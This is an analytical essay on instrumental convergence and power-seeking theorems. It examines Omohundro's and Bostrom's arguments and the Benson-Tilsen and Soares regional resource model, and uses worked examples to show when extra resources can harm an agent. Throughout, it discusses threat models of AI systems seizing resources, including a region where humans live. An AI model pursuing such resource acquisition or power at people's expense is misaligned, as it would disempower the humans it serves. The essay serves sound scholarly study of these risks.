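# Breakable and harmful resources in instrumental convergence and power-seeking theorems

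## The claim that resources never hurt an agent

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a means, or instrumental goal, is something it wants because it helps with something else. Common examples of shared means are survival, better technology, and resources such as energy, matter, money and computing power. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligent AI, compares the idea to drivers who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel.

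The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence claim its best-known forms between 2007 and 2014. Both were writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where the claim matters because it can be used to make predictions about machines whose final goals nobody knows. Other researchers have since tried to prove versions of it as theorems. Many of these arguments, both informal and formal, rely on the further assumption that an extra resource never leaves an agent worse off. This seems obvious for a full tank of petrol, but less obvious for forty litres of petrol stored in a cellar, where it could catch fire.

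### Agents, rewards and policies

In this literature, an agent is anything that has goals and beliefs and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. This is roughly how Tarsney (2025) defines artificial agents in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A utility function represents the agent's goals by assigning each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If chance affects the result, a plan leads to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The standard assumption is that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney concedes that this is a substantive assumption about how agents reason, though it leaves open what they want.

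Much of the formal work uses Markov decision processes (MDPs) instead. An MDP is a model of states, actions and transition probabilities in which an agent chooses actions to collect reward. The agent receives reward at each step, rather than a single utility at the end, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Most of these models also discount later reward, so that it counts for less.

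Take a courier robot whose battery is either charged or flat. When charged, it can work slowly for an hour, deliver one parcel and stay charged, or work fast and deliver two parcels, with an even chance of ending the hour flat. When flat, it can only recharge, which takes an hour and earns nothing. Each parcel is a reward of 1, and each hour of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A policy of always working slowly is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Now let $V$ be the value, starting from a charged battery, of working fast whenever possible. Starting flat is worth $0.9V$, since the robot first loses an hour, so

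$$V = 2 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.9V\right) = 2 + 0.855V,$$

which gives $V \approx 13.79$. No other policy does better. That makes 13.79 the optimal value of the charged state: the most reward the robot can expect from there if it acts as well as it can.

Suppose the robot also has a holding, which is a resource the agent has and has not yet used up. In this case, the holding is a single-use power pack that refills a flat battery on the spot. The robot's optimal value $W$ then satisfies $W = 2 + 0.9(\tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}V)$, which gives about 14.92, so the pack is worth a little over one parcel. The equations implicitly assume that the pack weighs nothing, lasts until it is used and cannot catch fire.

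### The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, uses the example of a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argues there that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own lights. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has reason to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it behaves like an expected-utility maximizer. Such a maximizer will want space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these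 allows it to do better at almost any goal, and a goal like playing chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

Omohundro moves from rationality to resources in one sentence. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others away from them. Both benefits depend on the resource lasting. If a resource spoils within a week, acquiring it a year early gives the agent no extra use.

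Omohundro qualifies his claims, saying that the drives appear unless someone counteracts them and that resources help with almost all goals. He also describes one possession that a system might be better off without. If storing its own utility function took up a lot of space, the system might delete the parts it never expected to use, though Omohundro thought this unlikely to come up.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the instrumental convergence thesis in the form that later writers quote. He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal across many possible final goals and circumstances, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. His case for including resources considers both what they can be used for and what it takes to acquire them.

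Bostrom argued that mature technology could turn basic resources to almost any purpose. More computing power would let a superintelligence run faster or for longer, and spare matter could go into backup systems and perimeter defences. He also expected acquiring more resources to become much easier. Once an agent can build a self-replicating space probe, a single successful launch is enough for it to gradually colonize much of the observable universe. So even an agent that cares only about the small region around its home planet has reason to harvest distant matter, which it can use to compute better plans for that region and to fortify it. Steeply declining returns need not stop the agent, because acquiring resources also keeps getting easier. In a footnote, he gave the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on spending resources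 forever to recheck that there really are 32, provided that gathering the resources carried "no relevant cost".

Bostrom described some ways in which that proviso fails. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, lacks the technology to turn raw matter into something useful, or has rivals of similar power. An agent that starts late may find everything taken. He added that uncertainty about whether other superintelligences exist might qualify the argument in important ways that nobody yet understood. These limits all concern getting resources, and his section on resource acquisition gives no corresponding limits on keeping them.

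Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom recognized that keeping things can have drawbacks. Knowledge and intelligence take up storage and processing, so an agent might prefer less of both. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Formal models imply that information never has negative value, but Bostrom pointed out that they rely on idealizations, such as the assumption that other agents cannot see what an agent knows. He also listed reasons why a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, might decline to develop a technology. One was that the technology could threaten the singleton's stability, or make matters worse if the singleton broke apart. A world government might not want an easy way of producing weapons of mass destruction to exist, in case it one day lost control. The same reasoning applies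 to a good deal of matter and energy. Enriched uranium is a resource, and a government that fears its own collapse has the same reason to want less of it. Bostrom never extended the point to matter and energy, and his 2014 book on superintelligence repeats the argument for resources with essentially the same limits.

### Harmless, useful and worth acquiring

Three different claims are often grouped under the term "instrumental convergence". The one that sounds weakest is that a resource is never harmful to have, meaning that for every goal and situation considered, the agent's optimal value with the resource is at least as high as without it. The second is that the resource is usually useful, so that for most goals and situations the optimal value is strictly higher with it. The third is that the resource is worth acquiring, meaning that getting it is better than the agent's best alternative,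 even after counting everything the agent has to spend or give up to get it.

The courier robot shows that a resource can be useful without being worth fetching. A power pack raises the robot's optimal value from 13.79 to 14.92. But if fetching one takes an hour in which the robot delivers nothing, fetching it is worth 0.9 × 14.92, or about 13.43, which is less than the 13.79 the robot gets by continuing its round.

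In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be valuable for it to have, and that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile anything on the way to the shop, because every detour delays the milk.

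One could reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost, and Bostrom's example of the probes is a version of this reply. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low has assumed something about the agent's desires. Better technology does reduce the matter and energy an agent must use to get more, which settles the question for agents that care about little else. It helps much less in the milk example, where the cost is delay.

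Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and adds a third claim. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The robbery would damage these other goals, whereas the drawbacks in Gallow's billionaire example were time and the risk of failure.

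The claim that resources never hurt an agent is weaker in one way than the claim that they are useful, since the key to a demolished house is harmless but useless. It is stronger in another way because it allows no exceptions, whereas something can be useful to most agents and still ruin a few, as petrol does. One can make the claim true by definition by counting only abilities that have no drawbacks. Gallow says such abilities are never bad to have, but the same is true of birthday candles and a talent for dancing the Macarena if they have no drawbacks, and nobody predicts that robots will seek those. If power instead means having more options, the claim can fail, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them.

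### Three conditions on holding something

Arguments about resources usually rest on the assumption that a held resource stays intact until the agent uses it, requires no upkeep, and endangers nothing else. When that assumption is false, the claim that resources never hurt an agent depends on three narrower conditions.

Free disposal is the ability to get rid of a holding at no cost. A dead refrigerator lacks it, since the owner usually has to pay someone to take it away. Timing also matters. Disposal is immediate if it works before anything can go wrong. A depot that accepts old petrol free of charge on Saturday offers free disposal but not immediate disposal, because the petrol could catch fire on Friday.

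Costless holding means that keeping the resource takes nothing from the agent's other assets or goals. A piano that does not fit in its owner's flat is not costless to hold, because the owner pays for storage every month. If the robot cannot put the pack down, and the weight cuts its fast rounds from two parcels an hour to 1.3, its optimal value drops to about 13.65, slightly below that of a robot with no pack. The cost need not be material. Someone whose goal is a bare room is worse off with a piano in it, even if keeping it there is free.

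Confined loss is the condition that when a resource fails, the agent loses only that resource and is otherwise as it would have been without it. A light bulb that burns out in its box meets this condition. If a can of petrol burns the building down, the result is a spreading loss, which also damages the agent's other assets, options or goals.

How much this matters depends on the hazard rate, the probability that a holding fails in a given period. If a failed pack only goes dead, the robot's optimal value stays between 13.79 and 14.92 at any hazard rate, so the pack may be worthless but never harmful. Now suppose that a failing pack burns up the robot, ending all future deliveries, and that the robot cannot drop it. The pack spares the robot a recharge that it would otherwise need after half of its fast hours, and each recharge reduces the value of everything to come by a tenth. The pack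 is therefore worth a risk of up to 5 percent an hour of losing everything. Above that hazard rate, the robot with more resources has the lower optimal value.

An agent does not need all three protections at once. A robot can safely ignore the pack's weight and chemistry if it can drop the pack immediately and without penalty. If it cannot drop the pack, it can still ignore it safely as long as carrying it does not burden the robot and any loss is confined. The general proof that an extra resource cannot hurt uses similar reasoning, in which a richer agent copies a poorer one's plan.

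The published theorems use different models, so they make different assumptions about the resources an agent holds. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares model an agent that gathers resources from separate regions of a universe. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), qualifies their result with the condition that a resource's usefulness must outweigh what it takes to extract it. This condition again concerns getting a resource, not keeping it. Alexander Turner and colleagues count the options open to an agent in an MDP. Tarsney observes that such theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. For resources that can break or do damage, the question is which theorems need free disposal, which need costless holding or confined loss, and which build one of these assumptions into the model without stating it.

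## Why an extra resource cannot hurt, and when the proof fails

The usual proof that an extra resource cannot hurt, called the imitation argument, is that an agent with the resource can act as if it lacked it, and so can always do at least as well as an agent without it. This works for any goal because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But it assumes that acting as if a resource were absent leads to the same results as not having it. That assumption fails for petrol stored in a cellar, which can catch fire and destroy the house even if the owner acts as if it isn't there.

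### The imitation argument, step by step

Write the agent's situation as a pair $(x, r)$. Here $r$ is the holding, and $x$ is everything else that matters to the agent's future, including its other assets, its location and the state of the world around it. The same situation without the holding is $(x, \varnothing)$. In each period $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $u(x_t, a_t)$. A chance event $w_{t+1}$ then occurs, and everything else changes according to some rule

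$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_{t+1}).$$

Let $V(x, r)$ be the agent's optimal value. We want to prove that $V(x, r) \ge V(x, \varnothing)$. The "richer agent" starts with the holding, and the "poorer agent" starts without it.

1. Take the poorer agent's best plan. It specifies an action for every way that $x$ might develop.
2. Let the richer agent follow that plan, looking only at $x$ and leaving $r$ alone. It can do so if having the holding has not made any action unavailable.
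3. Suppose that both agents meet the same chance events. They start from the same $x$, so they take the same action and arrive at the same new $x$. There they again take the same action, and so on, which means that $x$ evolves identically for both.
4. Both agents therefore collect the same reward in every period. This is true for every possible run of luck, and each run is equally likely for both agents, so their expected rewards are equal too.
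5. Copying thus earns the richer agent exactly $V(x, \varnothing)$. Copying is only one of its possible plans, and $V(x, r)$ is the value of its best plan, so $V(x, r)$ cannot be lower.

Matching the two agents' luck is only a way to compare them, so they need not exist side by side. The comparison requires that holding the resource not change the probabilities of the events. A gold bar violates this condition if burglars hear about it, because owning it then makes a burglary more likely.

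The argument gives only a lower bound on the richer agent's value. For the courier robot with a power pack, that bound is 13.79, and the pack adds value only when the robot stops copying and uses it.

The guarantee also concerns expected value, so a richer agent can still end up worse off through bad luck. A clinic that buys a backup generator might start storing vaccines it would otherwise have ordered weekly. If the generator fails during a power cut, the clinic loses more than it would have without one. But the clinic could have kept to the safer plan of ordering weekly, so if it chose well, storing vaccines was better on average, even counting the risk of failure.

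Decision theorists have long applied the same reasoning to information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Tarsney points out that an agent given free information can still choose any lottery that was available without it, because the agent can take the same action whatever it learns.

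Tarsney also suggests that money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power in a similar sense, but concedes that treating them as helpful for any end "involves quite a bit of idealization". The argument fits information unusually well, because a fact that the agent ignores will seldom do harm.

### Ignoring a holding and discarding it

The richer agent can copy the poorer one in two different ways, and either is enough to prove the claim.

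The richer agent can ignore $r$ and copy the poorer agent, provided that holding $r$ is costless and any loss is confined. Costless holding means that $x$ and the agent's rewards develop as they would without $r$. Confined loss means that if $r$ fails, the agent loses $r$ but $x$ is unchanged. The richer agent is then in exactly the poorer agent's situation and can keep copying that agent. This argument works at any hazard rate, even 99 percent.

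A loss is confined to a holding if it leaves everything else no worse than it would have been for the same agent without the holding. If a flood ruins both a spare pump and the cellar where the owner kept it, the loss is still confined, because the cellar would have flooded anyway. If the pump leaks oil into the cellar, the loss is not confined, because the cellar would have been undamaged without the pump.

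Alternatively, if disposal is free and immediate, the richer agent can discard the holding before doing anything else. It is then in situation $(x, \varnothing)$ and can follow the poorer agent's plan, however dangerous or expensive the holding would have been to keep. But disposal must also be complete. A company that sells a polluted site but remains liable for the clean-up still has the part of the holding that could hurt it.

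Economists often use free disposal in this way to justify assuming that more is never worse. Yang (2012), in *Free disposal, monotonicity and equilibrium*, expresses the effect as an operation on the agent's utility function. If $u(A)$ is the utility of having a bundle of objects $A$, then being able to throw objects away replaces it with

$$\hat{u}(A) = \max_{B \subseteq A} u(B),$$

which is the utility of the best bundle $B$ that the agent can make by keeping some or all of $A$. Yang calls this the monotonic cover of $u$. In one of his examples, a bundle of two objects gives an agent a utility of 9. A third object lowers this to 8, and on its own the third object is worth −6. With free disposal, the three objects together are worth 9 again, and the unwanted object on its own is worth 0.

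Discarding something can even leave an agent strictly better off. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) describes a market where this happens. One trader starts with 20 units of a good and the other with 10 units of a different good. After trading at market prices, the first trader has 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second. If the first trader destroys 10 of the 20 units before the market opens, the remaining units become so much more valuable that the trader ends up with 5 units of each good. The extra 10 units harm the trader only if the trader has to bring them to market. Nothing breaks in that case, but the extra units worsen the prices at which the trader deals.

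Breakage alone therefore never makes a holding harmful. A holding can hurt an agent only if the agent cannot discard it immediately and without loss, and either keeping it causes a loss or its failure damages something else. The imitation argument assumes that the holding does not remove any of the agent's other options or change how other people behave. One can count such effects as losses from keeping the holding, as with the trader's prices.

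### A published version of the proof

In *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Monotone Value Functions*, Jiang and Powell (2014) prove a closely related theorem about decision problems that end after a fixed number of periods. They remark that in problems with free disposal or without holding costs, the optimal value is likely never to fall as the agent's resources increase. They split each state into $m$, which might be the amount of a resource, and $i$, which covers everything else, such as prices or the weather. The theorem is about states that differ only in $m$.

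The theorem has three conditions. First, if two agents differ only in how much of the resource they hold, and they take the same action and meet the same chance event, the one that started with more must still have at least as much as the other, and everything else must still be equal. Second, having more of the resource must never lower the reward from any action. Third, the chance events must be independent of the amount held.

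Jiang and Powell show that, under these conditions, having more never lowers the optimal value. Their proof works backwards from the final period, where the result follows directly from the condition on rewards. In each earlier period, every action gives the richer agent at least as much reward now and at least as good a position next period as it gives the poorer agent, so the richer agent's best action is at least as good as the poorer agent's.

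A resource that breaks can meet all three conditions. One can treat "the spare part cracks" as a chance event that is equally likely whether or not the agent owns a spare part, and that changes nothing for an agent without one. Petrol that burns down a building cannot meet the conditions, because after the fire the agent that had petrol and the agent that didn't differ in more than the petrol. The theorem has no separate condition about disposal, so it corresponds to an agent ignoring a resource rather than discarding it.

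The condition on rewards determines whether the theorem shows that having more never hurts or that it never helps. Jiang and Powell apply the theorem with the inequalities reversed to a model of diabetes treatment, in which the state records blood glucose, body mass index and the severity of side effects. In that model, a higher level of any of these never raises the patient's optimal value.

### What a dangerous holding is worth

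A simple formula gives the amount of damage a holding's failure must cause for the agent to be better off without the holding. The model and its numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a holding yields a benefit $b$ in each period and has a hazard rate of $h$ per period. When it fails, the benefits stop and the agent's other assets and goals suffer damage worth $D$, in the same units as $b$. The agent never discards the holding and has a discount factor of $\gamma$ (0.9 for the courier robot).

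Let $W$ be the difference that the holding makes to the agent's expected discounted reward. In the first period the agent gains $b$ and expects to lose $hD$. With probability $1 - h$ the holding survives, and the agent then faces the same prospect one period later. So

$$W = b - hD + \gamma(1-h)W, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W = \frac{b - hD}{1 - \gamma(1-h)}.$$

The table uses $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its last column shows what the holding is worth if the agent can discard it for free before the first period, so the value there is never negative.

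| Hazard rate $h$ | Damage $D$ | Value $W$ if never discarded | Value with immediate free disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 60 | −6.7 | 0 |

A 2 percent hazard rate removes about two thirds of the holding's value even when failure damages nothing else. The risk of failure reduces the weight of future benefits just as impatience does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ by treating $1 - \gamma$ as the probability, at each step, that the whole process ends and yields no further reward. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives the corresponding result in continuous time, where a known and constant hazard rate $\lambda$ gives $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. In the example,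 discounting and breakage combine into a single factor of 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.9702. An agent with that discount factor would also value an unbreakable holding at 33.6.

This equivalence requires a constant, known hazard rate. Many real holdings become more likely to fail with age or heavy use, and $W$ then has no such simple formula.

The holding becomes harmful when $D$ exceeds $b/h$, which is 50 in the example. A holding with a 2 percent chance of failing each period lasts 50 periods on average, so at the break-even point the damage equals the total benefit the holding yields over its average lifetime. The discount factor doesn't change this point, only how good or bad the holding is, so a more patient agent loses more from a harmful one. With $D = 60$, keeping the holding loses an agent about 0.4 if its discount factor is 0.5, and 6.7 if it is 0.99.

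Making a holding more reliable is not enough to make it safe if the possible damage is large. Suppose it fails on average once in 10,000 periods, and the failure does damage of 20,000. Then $hD$ is 2, twice the benefit per period, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the holding is worth about −99. The agent would probably keep it for a very long time before it failed.

Any upkeep is subtracted from $b$. In the $D = 40$ case, upkeep of 0.3 per period lowers the holding's value from 6.7 to about −3.4. If upkeep exceeds the benefit, the holding is harmful even if it never breaks.

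The formula also shows how the imitation argument fails. An agent that ignores the holding gets no benefit from it but still bears the risk. When $D$ is 40, this agent does about 26.8 worse than an agent with no holding, so imitating the agent with no holding no longer guarantees doing at least as well. But an agent that uses the holding still gains 6.7. A holding that the agent can neither safely ignore nor immediately discard may therefore still be worth having, but no general proof settles this, so one has to compare its benefits and risks.

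In the table's last column, the agent gets a single perfect chance to discard the holding. Slow or costly disposal would protect the agent less. The formula also treats $D$ as a fixed sum for one holding, so one cannot add the values of several holdings that might fail together.

### Stating the condition or building it into the model

Some models define resources in a way that rules out harmful ones. In *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, Dolgov and Durfee (2011) model resources as things that make actions possible. A delivery agent needs a truck to deliver furniture, and both a truck and a forklift to deliver appliances. The value of a set of resources is the value of the best policy it makes feasible.

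Trucks in the running example can break. Delivering appliances pays better than delivering furniture but causes more wear, so after the first year the truck has a 10 percent chance of failing each year unless the agent has it serviced. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no limit on resources, the agent's optimal value is about 95.3 with a truck in good condition and about 86.7 with a broken one that it can pay to repair. The agent can also do nothing at any time, which earns zero and leaves its state unchanged. An agent without a truck can only do nothing, so an agent with a truck can always do the same, even after a breakdown.

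Dolgov and Durfee prove that their framework can represent any utility function over sets of indivisible resources in which a larger set is never worse. It can represent only such functions, because every policy that is feasible with a smaller set remains feasible with a larger one. The framework therefore cannot represent a resource that harms its holder. It does include limits on money, space and staff, but the agent chooses which resources to take before it starts and can leave behind any it does not want, which amounts to free disposal at the outset.

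Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, state the corresponding condition openly. They consider what they call a "pure expansion of options". Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies open to an agent without a resource and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it with the resource, where $\Pi_2$ contains everything in $\Pi_1$. Keep the agent's objective, its history and the model of its environment the same, and let $V(\pi)$ be the expected value of following policy $\pi$. If the existing options keep their values and remain available at no extra cost, then

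$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ \ge\ \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where the supremum, written sup, is the highest value that the agent can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

A breakable holding can satisfy this condition. If keeping it uses up nothing the agent needs and losing it damages nothing else, every old policy is worth exactly what it was before. Immediate free disposal also satisfies the condition, since the agent can recreate each old policy by discarding the holding and then proceeding as before. The condition fails if the agent has to keep a holding that might burn down its workshop, because the fire risk lowers the value of every policy that relies on the workshop. Sienicki and Sienicki add that acquiring a resource may take time, change the environment or provoke a response from others, and that an analysis has to count these effects instead of treating acquisition as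 an expansion of options with no downside. They conclude that resources are valuable for some objectives in some environments.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, published that June, starts from the assumption that more is better. Qian defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. The agent divides a total amount $E$ of a resource, such as energy, computing power or money, among several uses. His first axiom is that value increases with the amount devoted to each use, though by less and less. With two further axioms, about adding up separate uses and about changing the units of measurement, this leads to

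$$V = \sum_i k_i \ln e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the amount devoted to use $i$ and $k_i$ is that use's importance to the goal. If the agent divides the resource in the best way, doubling the total always adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, times the sum of the weights $k_i$. This is stronger than the claim that resources never hurt, because every extra unit strictly helps, however much the agent already has.

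Qian acknowledges that all-or-nothing goals, fully satisfiable goals, and a taste for risk violate the axiom and lie outside the theory. He does not list upkeep or damage to other assets among these exceptions. His model of growth over time does allow losses, since each unit the agent commits returns some multiple of itself, possibly zero. But the multiple is never negative, so a failed investment can destroy only what the agent put into it, which is another form of confined loss.

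One could defend the axiom by having $e_i$ count only resources in productive use, so that petrol stored in a cellar does not count until somebody burns it in an engine. That would make the axiom more plausible, but it would not help decide whether to keep petrol in the cellar. The theory assumes that extra resources help, so it cannot be independent evidence that they are harmless.

### The best plan and what a system actually does

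The imitation argument compares the best plans available to two agents, but a real system may not follow its best plan. Sienicki and Sienicki note that their own inequality does not settle whether a system that has learned its behaviour will use its extra options well. Experiments with language models show that the difference between the best plan and actual behaviour can matter even for resources that look easy to ignore.

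*ComplexMCP* (2026) tested how language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools perform as the number of irrelevant tools grows. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with more than 300 tools. More recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, largely avoided the problem. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models called tools 0.93 times on average even for simple questions, and Gemini 3's score was 11.49 percent lower when it reasoned with tools than without them. The paper attributes this drop to the unnecessary text that tool calls added to the model's context.

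These results are compatible with the imitation argument. Tool descriptions take up some of the limited text that a model can process at once, so merely having tools can be a slight disadvantage. A model that calls a tool it does not need would usually have done better to ignore it. An optimal agent would call the tool only when doing so helped.

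## The regional resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was one of the earliest attempts to prove instrumental convergence. It models an agent that takes resources from some regions of a universe and uses them to improve others. Thorstad notes that most other theorems of this kind build on a different model, by Turner and colleagues. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that, under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". They add that the proofs are not difficult, and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious. The proofs are easy largely because of how the model treats resources the agent already has.

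### Regions, resources and lunches

The universe consists of $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$ and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ there. The region's next state depends only on these two things:

$$s_i^{t+1} = T_i(a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

The agent also has a set of resources $R^t$. At each step it can allocate some of them to regions, and the set $R_i^t$ that it allocates to region $i$ determines which actions it can take there. The action then returns a set of resources, written $T^R_i(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t)$, which may be larger or smaller than the set that went in. The agent's resources at the next step are

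$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T^R_i(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t),$$

which is everything it did not allocate, plus everything the regions gave back.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resource" very broadly, so a technology that an action requires but does not use up can count as one. They represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until the agent has obtained and spent certain resources. The action HALT is always possible and needs no resources.

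The agent stops after a finite number of steps, and its utility depends only on the final state of the universe. This utility is the sum of a separate utility $U_i(s_i)$ for each region. The agent chooses the feasible strategy, meaning a whole sequence of actions and allocations, that maximizes this sum. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. Anything it does in such a region is purely instrumental, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can ask whether an agent that doesn't care about the region where humans live would leave that region alone.

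A null action in a region returns nothing beyond what the agent put in. An action preserves resources if it returns at least everything the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action yields something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their definition is stricter, because it requires each action to return its inputs by the next step. Panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them would qualify only if a step lasted a year.

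### Why idle resources are harmless here

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that since resources can only lead to more freedom of action, "they are never detrimental". This holds in their model only because of how they set it up.

In the equation for $R^{t+1}$, resources the agent leaves unallocated carry over in full, without breaking, spoiling or needing upkeep. The agent may leave any resource unallocated, and an unallocated resource affects nothing, so the agent effectively has free and immediate disposal. The model doesn't require that more resources in a region make more actions possible there, since the agent can always allocate fewer.

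The resource set $R^t$ does not appear in $T_i$, so petrol in the agent's stock cannot set fire to a region. It does not appear in the utility function either, so holding a resource cannot itself lower the agent's utility. A cheap lunch, by definition, returns its inputs undamaged. The model is also deterministic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, but the model contains no chance events to average over. They acknowledge that this is close to assuming omniscience.

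One could defend the model by treating dangerous things as parts of regions rather than as resources. The model allows a cellar full of petrol to be a region, with "full" and "burnt down" among its states and filling the cellar as an action. The agent's utility for the cellar would then include the effect of a fire. The petrol would no longer be a resource in the model's sense, so "never detrimental" would not apply to it. But the fire could not spread directly to the house next door if that were a separate region, because regions affect one another only through the resources the agent gets from them.

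### Lemma 1 and the three theorems

Lemma 1 is about an agent that is indifferent to region $i$ and takes only null actions there. Suppose region $i$ has a cheap lunch compatible with the agent's strategy, meaning that the lunch uses only resources the agent doesn't allocate to other regions. Then the agent can add the lunch to its strategy and do exactly as well as before.

The proof uses the imitation argument again, with the agent that takes the lunch copying the agent that doesn't. It shows by induction that the agent's resources with the lunch, $Q^t$, always contain its resources without it, $R^t$. The two sets are equal at the start. If $Q^t$ contains $R^t$, the agent can make the same allocations outside region $i$ and get the same resources back from those regions. The lunch returns all the resources put into it, and the null actions it replaces added nothing, so $Q^{t+1}$ contains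 $R^{t+1}$. The agent can therefore take the same actions everywhere outside region $i$, and every region it cares about ends in the same state.

Theorem 1 follows immediately. If some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action there. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so a free lunch in such a region is enough. The theorem establishes only that the agent would lose no utility by taking resources there, not that it will take any.

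Theorem 2 gives conditions under which every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region $i$. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region $i$. Suppose that with extra resources it could follow a plan $b$ in those regions with utility $U(b) > u$, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies those resources. Combining the lunch with the plan then yields $U(b)$ plus a constant for region $i$, while a strategy with only null actions there yields at most $u$ plus the same constant.

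Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about region $i$. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of that region. The conclusion still holds if $U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$, because the gain elsewhere is then larger than the most the agent could lose in region $i$.

All three theorems concern whether the agent takes at least one non-null action, which can be far less than seizing everything. For example, buying a sack of rice from the inhabitants is a non-null action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and expect the agent to trade as long as trading yields more than taking resources by force.

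### Resources that decay, and resources that damage each other

The model's rules can be relaxed to let resources fail. (The repairs and calculations from here on are illustrations, not published results.)

Suppose each item has its own chance of failing at each step, regardless of what else the agent holds or whether the item is in use. Then we can randomly sample the failures of every possible item in advance, and let $F^t$ be the set of items due to fail at step $t$. After the failures, the agent with the lunch has $Q^t \setminus F^t$ and the agent without it has $R^t \setminus F^t$. If $Q^t$ contained $R^t$, then $Q^t \setminus F^t$ contains $R^t \setminus F^t$, so the induction still holds.

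Probability theorists call this technique coupling. *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems* (2017) describes how to construct two random systems together so that the one that starts larger stays larger.

A strategy now has to specify what to do after each possible loss. The agent with the lunch can follow the same strategy as the agent without it, because it sees every failure that would have affected the other agent. If the lunch's inputs fail halfway through, the agent can halt in region $i$ and continue in the other regions.

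The requirement about use matters more. If the agent borrows a drill for the lunch and returns it blunt, the drill may fail before the original plan needs it. Free lunches avoid this problem because the agent borrows nothing for them.

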